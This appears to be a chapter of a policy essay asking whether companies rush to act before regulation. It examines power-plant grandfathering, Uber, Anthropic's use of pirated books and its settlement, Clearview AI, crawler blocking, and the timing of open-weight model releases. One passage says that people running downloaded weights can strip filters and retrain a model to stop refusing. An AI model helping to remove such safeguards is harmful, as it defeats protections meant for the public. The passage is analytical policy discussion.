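Evidence from power plants provides little support for the claim that people hurry to act before rules take effect. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses data on nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States and finds that utilities prepared for regulation years ahead. A 1963 law gave the federal government its first authority to control air pollution. Officials barely used that authority, but utilities took the law as a sign that stricter rules were coming. They built taller smokestacks, installed pollution controls and put fewer new plants in counties with pollution monitors. After 1970, when regulators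 began pressing plants in counties that violated the new air quality standards, only plants built before 1963 lost productivity.

Utilities had good reasons to adapt instead of rushing. They could not generate electricity before the rule took effect and store it for later, because storage cost too much. A plant also lasts for decades and is expensive to refit, and its owner could not count on escaping every later rule. State and local regulators could still demand changes at an existing plant in a polluted county. The exemption from New Source Review was very valuable to utilities that had built their plants for other reasons, so a long-lasting advantage is poor evidence that anyone rushed to get it.

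Ending the exemption proved difficult, partly because the condition Congress attached to it required someone to decide which repairs amounted to a major modification. Lenient enforcement let owners rebuild a plant piece by piece and keep the exemption. Strict enforcement gave them a reason to leave old equipment alone, even when an upgrade would have made it cleaner, and *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of enforcement did reduce investment in existing plants.

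Successive administrations disagreed over how strict to be. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) described the Justice Department's continuing lawsuits against owners suspected of making major modifications without a permit. In 2019, Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency's Duty* accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of trying to let owners upgrade aging plants without review. According to EPA figures, 22% of coal plants then had no sulfur controls, and more than 80% polluted at higher rates than New Source Review typically allows.

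Hsu also recounts two arguments for the exemption. Refitting old plants is expensive, which Shavell stresses too, and some hold that a democratic government should not change the rules in the middle of the game. Both arguments are reasonable for a plant built in 1970, but much weaker if it is still running fifty years later. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), published in The Regulatory Review, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for grave and lasting damage to public health. In *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a debate on their book, they describe how the executive branch tried to limit the exemption's effects, most recently through the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan.

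In 1990 Congress finally regulated the old boilers by creating a market in sulfur dioxide permits and requiring exempt plants to take part. Existing plants received some permits free, based on the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, and their owners kept receiving them even after closing the plant. Owners therefore had no reason to keep an old boiler running just to keep the permits. Under New Source Review, by contrast, an owner who replaced an old boiler lost the exemption.

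The European Union's 2026 exemption for high-risk AI systems also ends if a system's design changes significantly, so a provider may choose to keep selling an old system instead of improving it. But software costs much less to replace than a boiler, and competition may force providers to update their systems anyway.

### Growing too big to ban

Unlike the forest owners and utilities, who acted within the law, Uber and Airbnb often entered cities where their business was arguably illegal and worked to change the law afterward. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) apply the title term to businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. They describe companies that start in a legal gray area, try to grow "too big to ban," and mobilize their users for political support.

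Most large American cities limited the number of taxis through special licenses, and many set the fares. According to the 2016 draft of Barry and Pollman's article, many observers ten years earlier would have called the legality of Uber's business questionable at best. Uber launched anyway, and by the time a city responded, it had to confront thousands of drivers and riders as well as the company.

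In 2015, New York mayor Bill de Blasio proposed capping the number of Uber's drivers. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and its supporters sent more than 20,000 emails in five days. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which supposedly showed what service would be like under the cap. Pressing it showed a 25-minute wait and a link to a petition. The city dropped the plan. Airbnb, which faced laws reserving short stays for hotels, won changes in many cities, including its home city, San Francisco.

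The approach failed in Austin, Texas. In May 2016, voters rejected a measure backed by Uber and its competitor Lyft that would have removed the city's requirement to fingerprint drivers. Both companies stopped operating in the city, then returned a year later after the state legislature overrode the city's rules. New York imposed a cap in 2018. It stopped issuing most new licenses but let cars that already had one continue, so the drivers who had joined during the three years of delay could keep working.

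Barry and Pollman also describe ResponsibleOhio, a group that spent over $20 million on a 2015 proposal to legalize marijuana in Ohio and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Voters rejected the proposal despite the spending. Unlike Uber, the group asked for permission before it had any customers who would miss the product.

These cases are good evidence that a company can keep what it gained while the rules were unclear, but weaker evidence that it rushed to act before the rules settled. Barry and Pollman say that some companies try to grow before regulators can respond. But competition with Lyft for the same drivers and riders gave Uber enough reason to expand quickly, so we can only suspect that the prospect of regulation made it move faster. In cities where the law already banned its service, Uber was breaking a rule rather than acting before one was made.

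There is a serious argument for this behavior. A city council without app-based rides can only guess how long people will wait, what they'll pay and whether they'll be safe. After a company has operated for a year, the council has accident records, prices and many residents who have used the service. Some taxi rules mainly protected the owners of existing licenses, and a company that had asked those cities for permission first might still be waiting for it. Pollman and Barry think that regulatory entrepreneurship could improve policymaking, bring together new political coalitions and make it easier for ordinary people to take part.

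They also warn of harm when a company's interests diverge from the public's. With the "de Blasio" button, for example, riders learned about the proposal through a forecast designed by a company that stood to lose from it. People who bear the costs, such as the neighbors of a short-term rental, have no app to organize them. A city could learn much of the same from a trial with a limited number of cars, without giving the company enough users to defeat the next rule. The argument is therefore stronger for allowing experiments than for letting a company decide how large its experiment will be.

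According to Pollman and Barry, such companies do best when they have mass appeal, can grow quickly and challenge state and local laws through politics rather than in court. A popular chatbot has mass appeal and can grow quickly. But American copyright law and export controls are federal, and courts are deciding the disputes over training data. A chatbot company's users may therefore help it more against a state AI law than against a publisher's lawsuit.

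### Four ways an early gain lasts

A legal exemption lasts because ending it usually takes another official decision, which its holders can oppose. Officials often protect past approvals even when they reject the rule behind them. When the wildlife agencies rescinded their definition of harm in 2026, they called it unlawful, but their final rule left in place the permits already issued under it. They wrote that reopening those permits would be "highly disruptive to settled expectations." Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by writing an end date into an exemption, but in 1977 Congress relied on old plants closing instead.

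Sunk assets, things already built or used up, can protect a gain without any exemption. The owner of a finished boiler will keep it running as long as sales cover fuel, labor and repairs, while a competitor who has yet to build one must cover construction too. A later rule can still reduce this advantage by making the old boiler more expensive to run. But no rule can restore a seventy-year-old pine once it is cut, so its owner can lose the gain only by paying for it afterward.

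A constituency is a group of people who would lose something if the government reversed an early gain. Uber's riders and drivers were a strong constituency in New York because they were numerous and Uber could reach them within minutes. Other groups have much less influence, such as the businesses that restored habitat for developers who needed permits under the old definition of harm. The Supreme Court had upheld that definition. Commenters on the 2026 change said that about $483 million had gone into species habitat, and that the proposal alone had discouraged another $300 million in planned investment. The agencies gave these losses little weight, called the income "regulatory rents," and went ahead with the change.

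A regulator's limited capacity can protect early movers even when the law is against them. Under the 1963 air pollution law, federal officials opened only five proceedings against polluters in four years. *Pit Bull or Paper Tiger?* (Taylor 2026) attributes the Endangered Species Act's weakness on private land partly to a lack of enforcement and partly to the difficulty of proving that a change to habitat had harmed an animal. Gains that depend on limited capacity are less secure than gains from an exemption, because a government can hire more inspectors or write a rule whose violations are easier to prove. But while it does so, early movers can build more and win more customers, and may no longer need weak enforcement to keep their gains.

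## Training data collected before copyright and privacy law was clear

Developers of large language models collected much of their early text before any court had decided whether copyright law let them train on it without permission. They copied the text, trained models on it, sold access to the models, and were then sued, often several years after the first download. A developer that is sued may win in court, settle with the copyright owners, or buy licenses for the text it needs next.

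The early steps are the easiest to undo. A developer can delete copied files, but undoing the training means discarding the model or training a new one without the disputed works. After the model goes on sale, the developer can still block certain answers or withdraw the service, but it keeps the revenue, the customers and its knowledge of which data works best. A court can then order it to pay or, in rare cases, to destroy the model. A license bought at that stage covers future use, but excuses the earlier copying only if the owners agree.

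### What Anthropic copied

The best-documented example comes from a lawsuit that three authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company built a library of books. In January or February 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021, he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen). Anthropic added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It could have bought many of these books, but chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog."

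Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Turvey emailed major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

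Engineers trained models on different selections from the library to see which improved the results. Deleting the books later would not erase what the engineers learned from those tests.

### Why the models survived the ruling

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered separately how Anthropic had obtained the books and what it had done with them. He ruled that training on them was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", since the models learned from the books to write something different. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. But the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Anthropic had added software to prevent that. The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren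 to write well would lead to more competing books.

Scanning the purchased books was fair use for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had paid for and destroyed. That reason did not apply to the pirated library, because the company had taken books it could have bought and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library.

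Under this ruling, a developer could break the law by downloading a book and still be entitled to train a model on it. In Fenwick's formula, the owners could collect a penalty F for the download, while the share s of the model's value that survived stayed close to 1. Silicon Canals notes that the ruling does not bind courts in other cases. The settlement ended the lawsuit before an appeals court could review the ruling.

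### The settlement, book by book

Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which greatly increased what Anthropic could lose. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, the company complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle and avoid damages of more than $1 trillion. At the maximum rate, damages for seven million works would come to $1.05 trillion.

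The final list was far shorter, at 482,460 works. According to Publishers Weekly, many of the files were duplicates or not books, and many titles lacked the required copyright registration. The list would have cost Anthropic about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work, and $72 billion at the maximum.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,109 for each work on the list. The same court noted in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on July 20, that this was about four times the minimum. Lawyers' fees and other costs took about $122 million, but owners had claimed only 440,490 of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that this left $3,127 for each claimed work. A publisher that still holds the rights normally receives half, leaving the author around $1,560.

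The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror and any copies made from them. It explicitly let the company keep its scans of purchased books. It did not require Anthropic to delete any model. When one author asked for such a deletion, the court replied that the request went beyond the settlement.

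In the agreement, Anthropic stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on either collection. Alsup had earlier found that the company trained some models on parts of both. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially.

The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but only for the listed works and up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce, and the settlement gives the company no license for future training. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Two law firms have appealed over fees, and a class member over the terms.

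The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of November 23, 2026. Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, but the agreement made that sum due within 30 days of a large stock offering. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's November offering triggered this clause.

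### Was $1.5 billion a deterrent?

In September 2025, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $183 billion and reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion. The settlement was therefore worth about 30% of a year's revenue at that rate, but less than 1% of the company's value. The annual revenue figure in Alsup's ruling, over $1 billion, was already out of date when the parties settled. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. The settlement is less than 0.1% of that amount.

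Anthropic could easily afford to pay, given these percentages, but that doesn't mean piracy was worthwhile, because most of the company's value may have nothing to do with the pirated books. If none of the models it sold had trained on LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, those collections may have contributed little beyond internal test results. Also, nobody in 2021 could have counted on a trillion-dollar valuation.

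The settlement is better compared with the cost of buying the books. If buying and scanning a book cost $20, Anthropic paid more than 150 times that for each work listed in the settlement. But it took about seven million files, and the settlement comes to only $214 per file. A company that expected a one-in-ten chance of paying that much would have expected to lose about $21 per file, roughly the price of buying the book. Many of the files were duplicates, so the company would have needed to buy fewer books, which makes piracy look somewhat worse.

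A young company also has less to fear from a penalty that arrives years later, because by then it may have failed and have little money left to collect, or have grown enough to pay out of much larger revenues, as Anthropic did. The prospect of paying $3,000 per book would probably deter an established company from using a pirate library today, since it can buy and scan books instead, but it would do less to deter a startup with no money. The settlement does not discourage training on books that a developer obtained lawfully.

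### Other courts, other answers

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had given too little weight to the harm to the market for books. In his view, a model that can produce endless competing works might undercut human authors even without copying their sentences, and that would often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm, and the decision covered only those thirteen.

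The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training, though he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them. A developer could therefore have owed much more under Alsup's approach than under Chhabria's for copying the same books in the same way.

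The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of millions of its articles. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, it alleged that the companies' products sometimes reproduced its text almost word for word. OpenAI argued that the newspaper had waited too long to sue over copying from before December 2020, since copyright claims expire after three years. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claims on that ground and let the main part of the case proceed.

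Neither case had produced an appellate ruling on fair use by the time Ross Intelligence lost its appeal in September 2026. That decision is unfavorable to developers, but it is unclear how widely it applies because Ross's tool competed with Westlaw. Alsup had already declined to apply the lower court's decision in the same case because Ross's tool did not write new text.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organization. It found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as copying them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. If a model contains copies,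 its developer may be infringing copyright for as long as it runs the model, even after deleting the original files.

Developers have a respectable defense. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Google's scanning of whole books for a search service was fair use, so a lawyer could reasonably have advised in 2021 that training would be too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Meta argued that unlicensed training was both legal and necessary. Two judges then largely accepted the argument that it was legal, at least on the evidence before them. Developers who held off until the law was certain would have had to wait past 2026.

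The defense is much weaker for books downloaded from pirate libraries. Google had borrowed its books from libraries that owned them, and Anthropic later showed that a developer could buy books in bulk. Judge Alsup doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought.

### Websites close to crawlers

Latecomers can still buy used books, but they have a harder time collecting web pages because many site owners responded to early collection by shutting out crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically. Owners can list the crawlers they want to exclude in a file called robots.txt, or state their wishes in the site's terms of service.

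Longpre and colleagues measured this change in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text for three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the domains that contributed the most text with 10,000 chosen at random. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to trace how the restrictions changed over several years.

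Between 2023 and 2024, sites that supplied about 5% of the text in C4 used robots.txt to block AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4. The restrictions increased sharply after OpenAI published the name of its crawler in August 2023 and site owners knew what to block.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It said more than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them.

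A developer that copied a news site in 2022 can keep training on those pages, while one that starts now must get permission, pay, or ignore the site's wishes. The Times agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon. A large company can afford many such deals, but a firm like Fenwick probably cannot. Early collection thus helped make training data scarce, and that scarcity now protects the developers that already have the data.

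But the advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest. A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Latecomers can also download old public datasets, including C4 itself, which Google built from a 2019 copy of the web. They mainly lack private collections made before sites restricted crawling, and recent pages from those sites.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without text from sites that had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. Models did worse on specialized subjects such as biomedicine when the researchers left out text from major publishers. Larger models need more text, so the loss could be greater for them. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that an early copy of the open web alone secures a lasting lead.

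### Clearview AI keeps its faces

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of people from social media and other websites to build a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software looks for other photographs of the same person. The database held about three billion images when The New York Times revealed it in January 2020. By 2024, Clearview claimed more than 50 billion.

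European privacy regulators ruled that Clearview had broken the law by collecting biometric data without people's consent. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Regulators also ordered it to stop collecting data on their countries' residents and delete what it had.

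Clearview has no office in the European Union and maintained that EU law did not apply to it. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said that earlier fines had not seemed to change the company's behavior. The regulator was also looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, saying that Clearview had ignored the authorities, which had found no way to enforce their fines.

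Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

American plaintiffs got further, partly because Clearview could not avoid American courts. An Illinois law from 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's biometric data. To settle claims under it and similar laws, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses. In March 2025, a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and its value depends on Clearview keeping their photographs.

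Clearview kept its database through all of this. The database is its product, so deleting it would have ended the business, whereas Anthropic could delete its pirated books and go on selling Claude. But Clearview is a poor example of a company acting before a rule existed. The Illinois law was nine years old when the company started, and the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Clearview was protected mainly because European regulators could not easily enforce their rules against it.

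### Why they hurried

The messages that companies disclosed in these lawsuits are good evidence that they hurried, but show little sign that they did so because a rule was coming. Anthropic wanted to avoid the trouble of negotiating with publishers, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company acknowledged downloading pirated books to save time and money. Its first downloads came more than three years before the authors sued. In his ruling, Alsup mentions no sign that the company copied more, or sooner, because it expected the law to tighten.

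Meta's messages point more clearly to rivalry. Its employees discussed licensing books, then turned to LibGen after the question went up to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. An internal email called the collection essential for matching the best models and said, on the basis of word of mouth, that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were already using it. Another passage warned that news coverage of the piracy could weaken Meta's position with regulators. Meta was thinking about future rules, but the warning gave it a reason to keep the downloads quiet, and perhaps not to make them at all, rather than to make them sooner.

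The absence of such evidence is weak proof that nobody rushed. The authors' lawyers were looking for messages showing that the companies knew the books were pirated, and had less use for messages about timing. Companies can also withhold their lawyers' advice, where a warning to collect data before the law changed would most likely appear.

Still, once Anthropic took the legal risk more seriously, it hired Turvey and started paying for books, though it could have downloaded more while the law remained unclear. That is hard to reconcile with a rush to act before the rules settled.

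## Model weights published before release rules exist

Anthropic could delete pirated books under its settlement because the files were on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot delete every copy. Anyone with enough disk space can download the weights, copy them and carry them across a border, and nobody keeps a complete list of who has done so. A court could order the developer to destroy its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

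Publication also weakens the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and quickly replace the model. People who run a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and, with a little more training, stop the model from refusing requests its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 2026 company statement that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use. He thought new training methods might make such models safer, but a developer would have to use those methods before publishing.

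A rule made after a model's weights are published can still stop the developer from publishing the next version and companies from hosting the current one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Large models are easier to control this way. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory on expensive chips, so most people will use the model through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. But a criminal group or foreign army that can afford the hardware can run the model itself.

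Copies of published weights last, but newer models soon surpass them. A developer that publishes a model's weights a month before a release rule takes effect avoids the rule for that model, but the rule will cover the successor that most users want a few months later.

Publishing early is also less profitable than copying early. Suppose Fenwick finishes its model for insurance letters and publishes the weights just before a law requires safety tests. The published model stays outside the law permanently, but competitors can now run it without paying Fenwick. Fenwick gains a reputation and perhaps some hosting customers, though the law can still regulate hosting. A company that earns its money by selling access to its models would rarely publish the weights just to avoid a rule. Publishing early makes more sense for a company that already planned to give its model away.

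### Two closed models, withdrawn and restored

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. As Khawam recounts, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that after two weeks the company received limited permission to release Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1.

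If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the department could still have stopped the company's own service, but every copy downloaded in those three days would have kept working. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

An executive order issued that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that developers now face licensing in practice.

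American developers thus had good reason to expect the government to control releases, but they couldn't find out what the rules would be. Some might have wanted to publish before the rules were set. But a company that published a model the government had just asked it to hold back could expect trouble over its next one.

### What early publication could save

Europe set the clearest deadline. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A provider that entered the market a day later had duties from the start. (The 2026 amendment's exemption for high-risk systems, described earlier, is a separate part of the same article.)

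The two extra years helped developers of open models less, because the Act already exempts them from much of the required documentation unless their model poses "systemic risk," a category for the most powerful models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. No regulator could enforce these duties before August 2026, so a small developer that released its model before the 2025 deadline avoided some paperwork and one year of possible fines.

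The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department soon decided to rescind, went further and exempted published weights altogether. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that this left most open-source development outside the controls. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the exemption could encourage countries to escape American control by publishing, since a powerful model trained on US-controlled chips would have come under export controls unless its developer released the weights. The exemption gave no reason to hurry, though, because a model published five years later would also have been exempt.

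The restrictions American officials discussed in July 2026 targeted Chinese models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List the year before, which would have required American companies to get a license to access those labs' models. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using distillation, or training on another model's output, to build Kimi K3. Lawfare also describes the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

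Early publication would only partly protect a model against such measures. The published copies would survive, but an American bank would probably stop using the model if its developer came under sanctions. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the U.S. government had not put open-weight labs on the Entity List over distillation. The dispute was still going on October 21, when Beijing Review reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objection in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

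### China's draft controls

Chinese developers had more to fear from their own government. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks in June 2026 covered restricting foreign access to the country's best models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options discussed there went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought a change might be imminent.

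In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and also called for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government wants both and had not yet decided how to balance them, though some listeners took the first remark as a decision in favor of open models.

The draft that the ministry published on October 16 was milder than a ban. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies on the proposed list. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds for large models. The draft restricts exports of a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

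- its computation reaches 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Technology already made public through open source or academic papers is exempt. Rong applies this exemption to particular models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are above the size limit, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and would otherwise be covered because of its ranking, but it is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit and is not exempt, because Baidu has kept it closed.

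The draft treats late publishers almost as well as early ones. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the ministry's promise of automatic licenses for releasing restricted AI technology as open source, with approval more or less on filing. The controls also exclude access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so Baidu can keep selling ERNIE abroad without publishing anything. In Fenwick's formula, W is then nearly as large as sV, so Baidu gains very little by rushing to publish ERNIE 5.0 before the final list takes effect.

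A developer would have more reason to hurry if it expected the final list to be harsher or officials to approve licenses less readily. Such expectations are plausible. In October, CNAS introduced *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by describing the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. In August, Cheung and Wang already saw Beijing moving toward a tiered system, with free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

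The ministry left little time to act before any rule applied. Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that exporters of the listed technologies must register from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect. Exports already under way had to be registered too. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that a state-affiliated social media account said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. For those releases, at least, neither company had tried to publish before registering.

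China had recently shown that it would reverse a different kind of export. Rong recounts how Manus, which developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a sale to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. Officials have no similar way to make foreign users give back DeepSeek's weights, which may be one reason to exempt what is already public.

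### Looking for a rush in the release dates

If developers rush to publish model weights ahead of a rule, releases should jump before the rule's date and slump after it, as with truck sales. The table lists some prominent open-weight releases near each event.

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties begin, August 2, 2025 | Kimi K2 (July 11), Qwen3-Coder (July 22), GLM-4.5 (July 28) | gpt-oss (August 5), DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 21), Grok 2 (August 23) |
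| US order to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | | GLM-5.2 (June 13) |
| Reports of Chinese talks, early July 2026 | | Kimi K3 (July 16) |
| Chinese draft controls, October 16, 2026 | | GLM-5.3 (reported October 22) |

The list is too short for a statistical test, and leaves out many smaller models. Still, the European date shows no obvious bunching.

The strongest counterexample is OpenAI's gpt-oss. State of AI describes the two models as the company's first with open weights since GPT-2, with reasoning close to that of o4-mini. OpenAI published them three days after the European date and so missed two years of relief. It had planned to publish in July, but chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, noting that the weights could not be withdrawn once published. A company of that size is very unlikely to have overlooked the deadline, so it seems to have decided that the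 tests, or something else, mattered more.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic. A Lawfare article attributes the timing to marketing, because Z.ai could offer a model that anyone could keep just after Anthropic's customers had lost theirs. The American order didn't bind Z.ai and was already in force, so Z.ai had no reason to rush the release to get ahead of it.

Kimi K3 is a better candidate for a release hurried to beat the rules. Moonshot released it about a week after the reports that Chinese officials might bar the publication of advanced models. Moonshot could not have trained the model in a week, but it could have brought the launch forward. However, the World AI Conference in Shanghai was under way the next day, with a Kimi K3 booth, and that explains the date at least as well. The American debate does not explain the date, because Bessent's threat, Kratsios's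 accusation and the industry's reply all came in the eight days after the release, which probably provoked much of that debate.

Open releases are also frequent enough to produce such coincidences. If labs published three major open models a month at random times, any given eight-day period would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

The evidence from the autumn is even weaker. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports the proposal and the release together but doesn't show that one caused the other. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late. It attributed the delay to new American limits on the use of overseas data centers and to OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation. The delay is only weak evidence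 against a rush, because Z.ai may have wanted to release the model sooner and been unable to.

Webster notes that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that open releases have continued. A developer that publishes one model after another for a year and a half under the same vague threat is probably following its usual strategy rather than rushing to release before a clampdown.

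People close to the industry mostly cite competition as the motive for publishing weights. State of AI argues that keeping the best weights closed may protect a lead but lose developers to models built elsewhere. It cites Reflection AI, an American startup that raised $2 billion in 2025 as a Western answer to DeepSeek. Cheung and Wang think China supports open weights partly to make up for its shortage of computing power and to give domestic chipmakers a model to optimize for. They also think China is taking advantage of the gap in American law. This last motive comes closest to racing to act before the rules settle, but it is a government's strategy and doesn't establish when any lab chose to publish.

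Several rules gave developers an incentive to publish early. For Chinese developers, the incentive was probably strongest in July 2026, when a ban was among the options. No developer has been proven to have published early for that reason. A company's internal launch schedule could provide proof if it showed that a release was moved to an earlier date after the July reports, but no such schedule has come to light.

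### Banning open weights or testing them first

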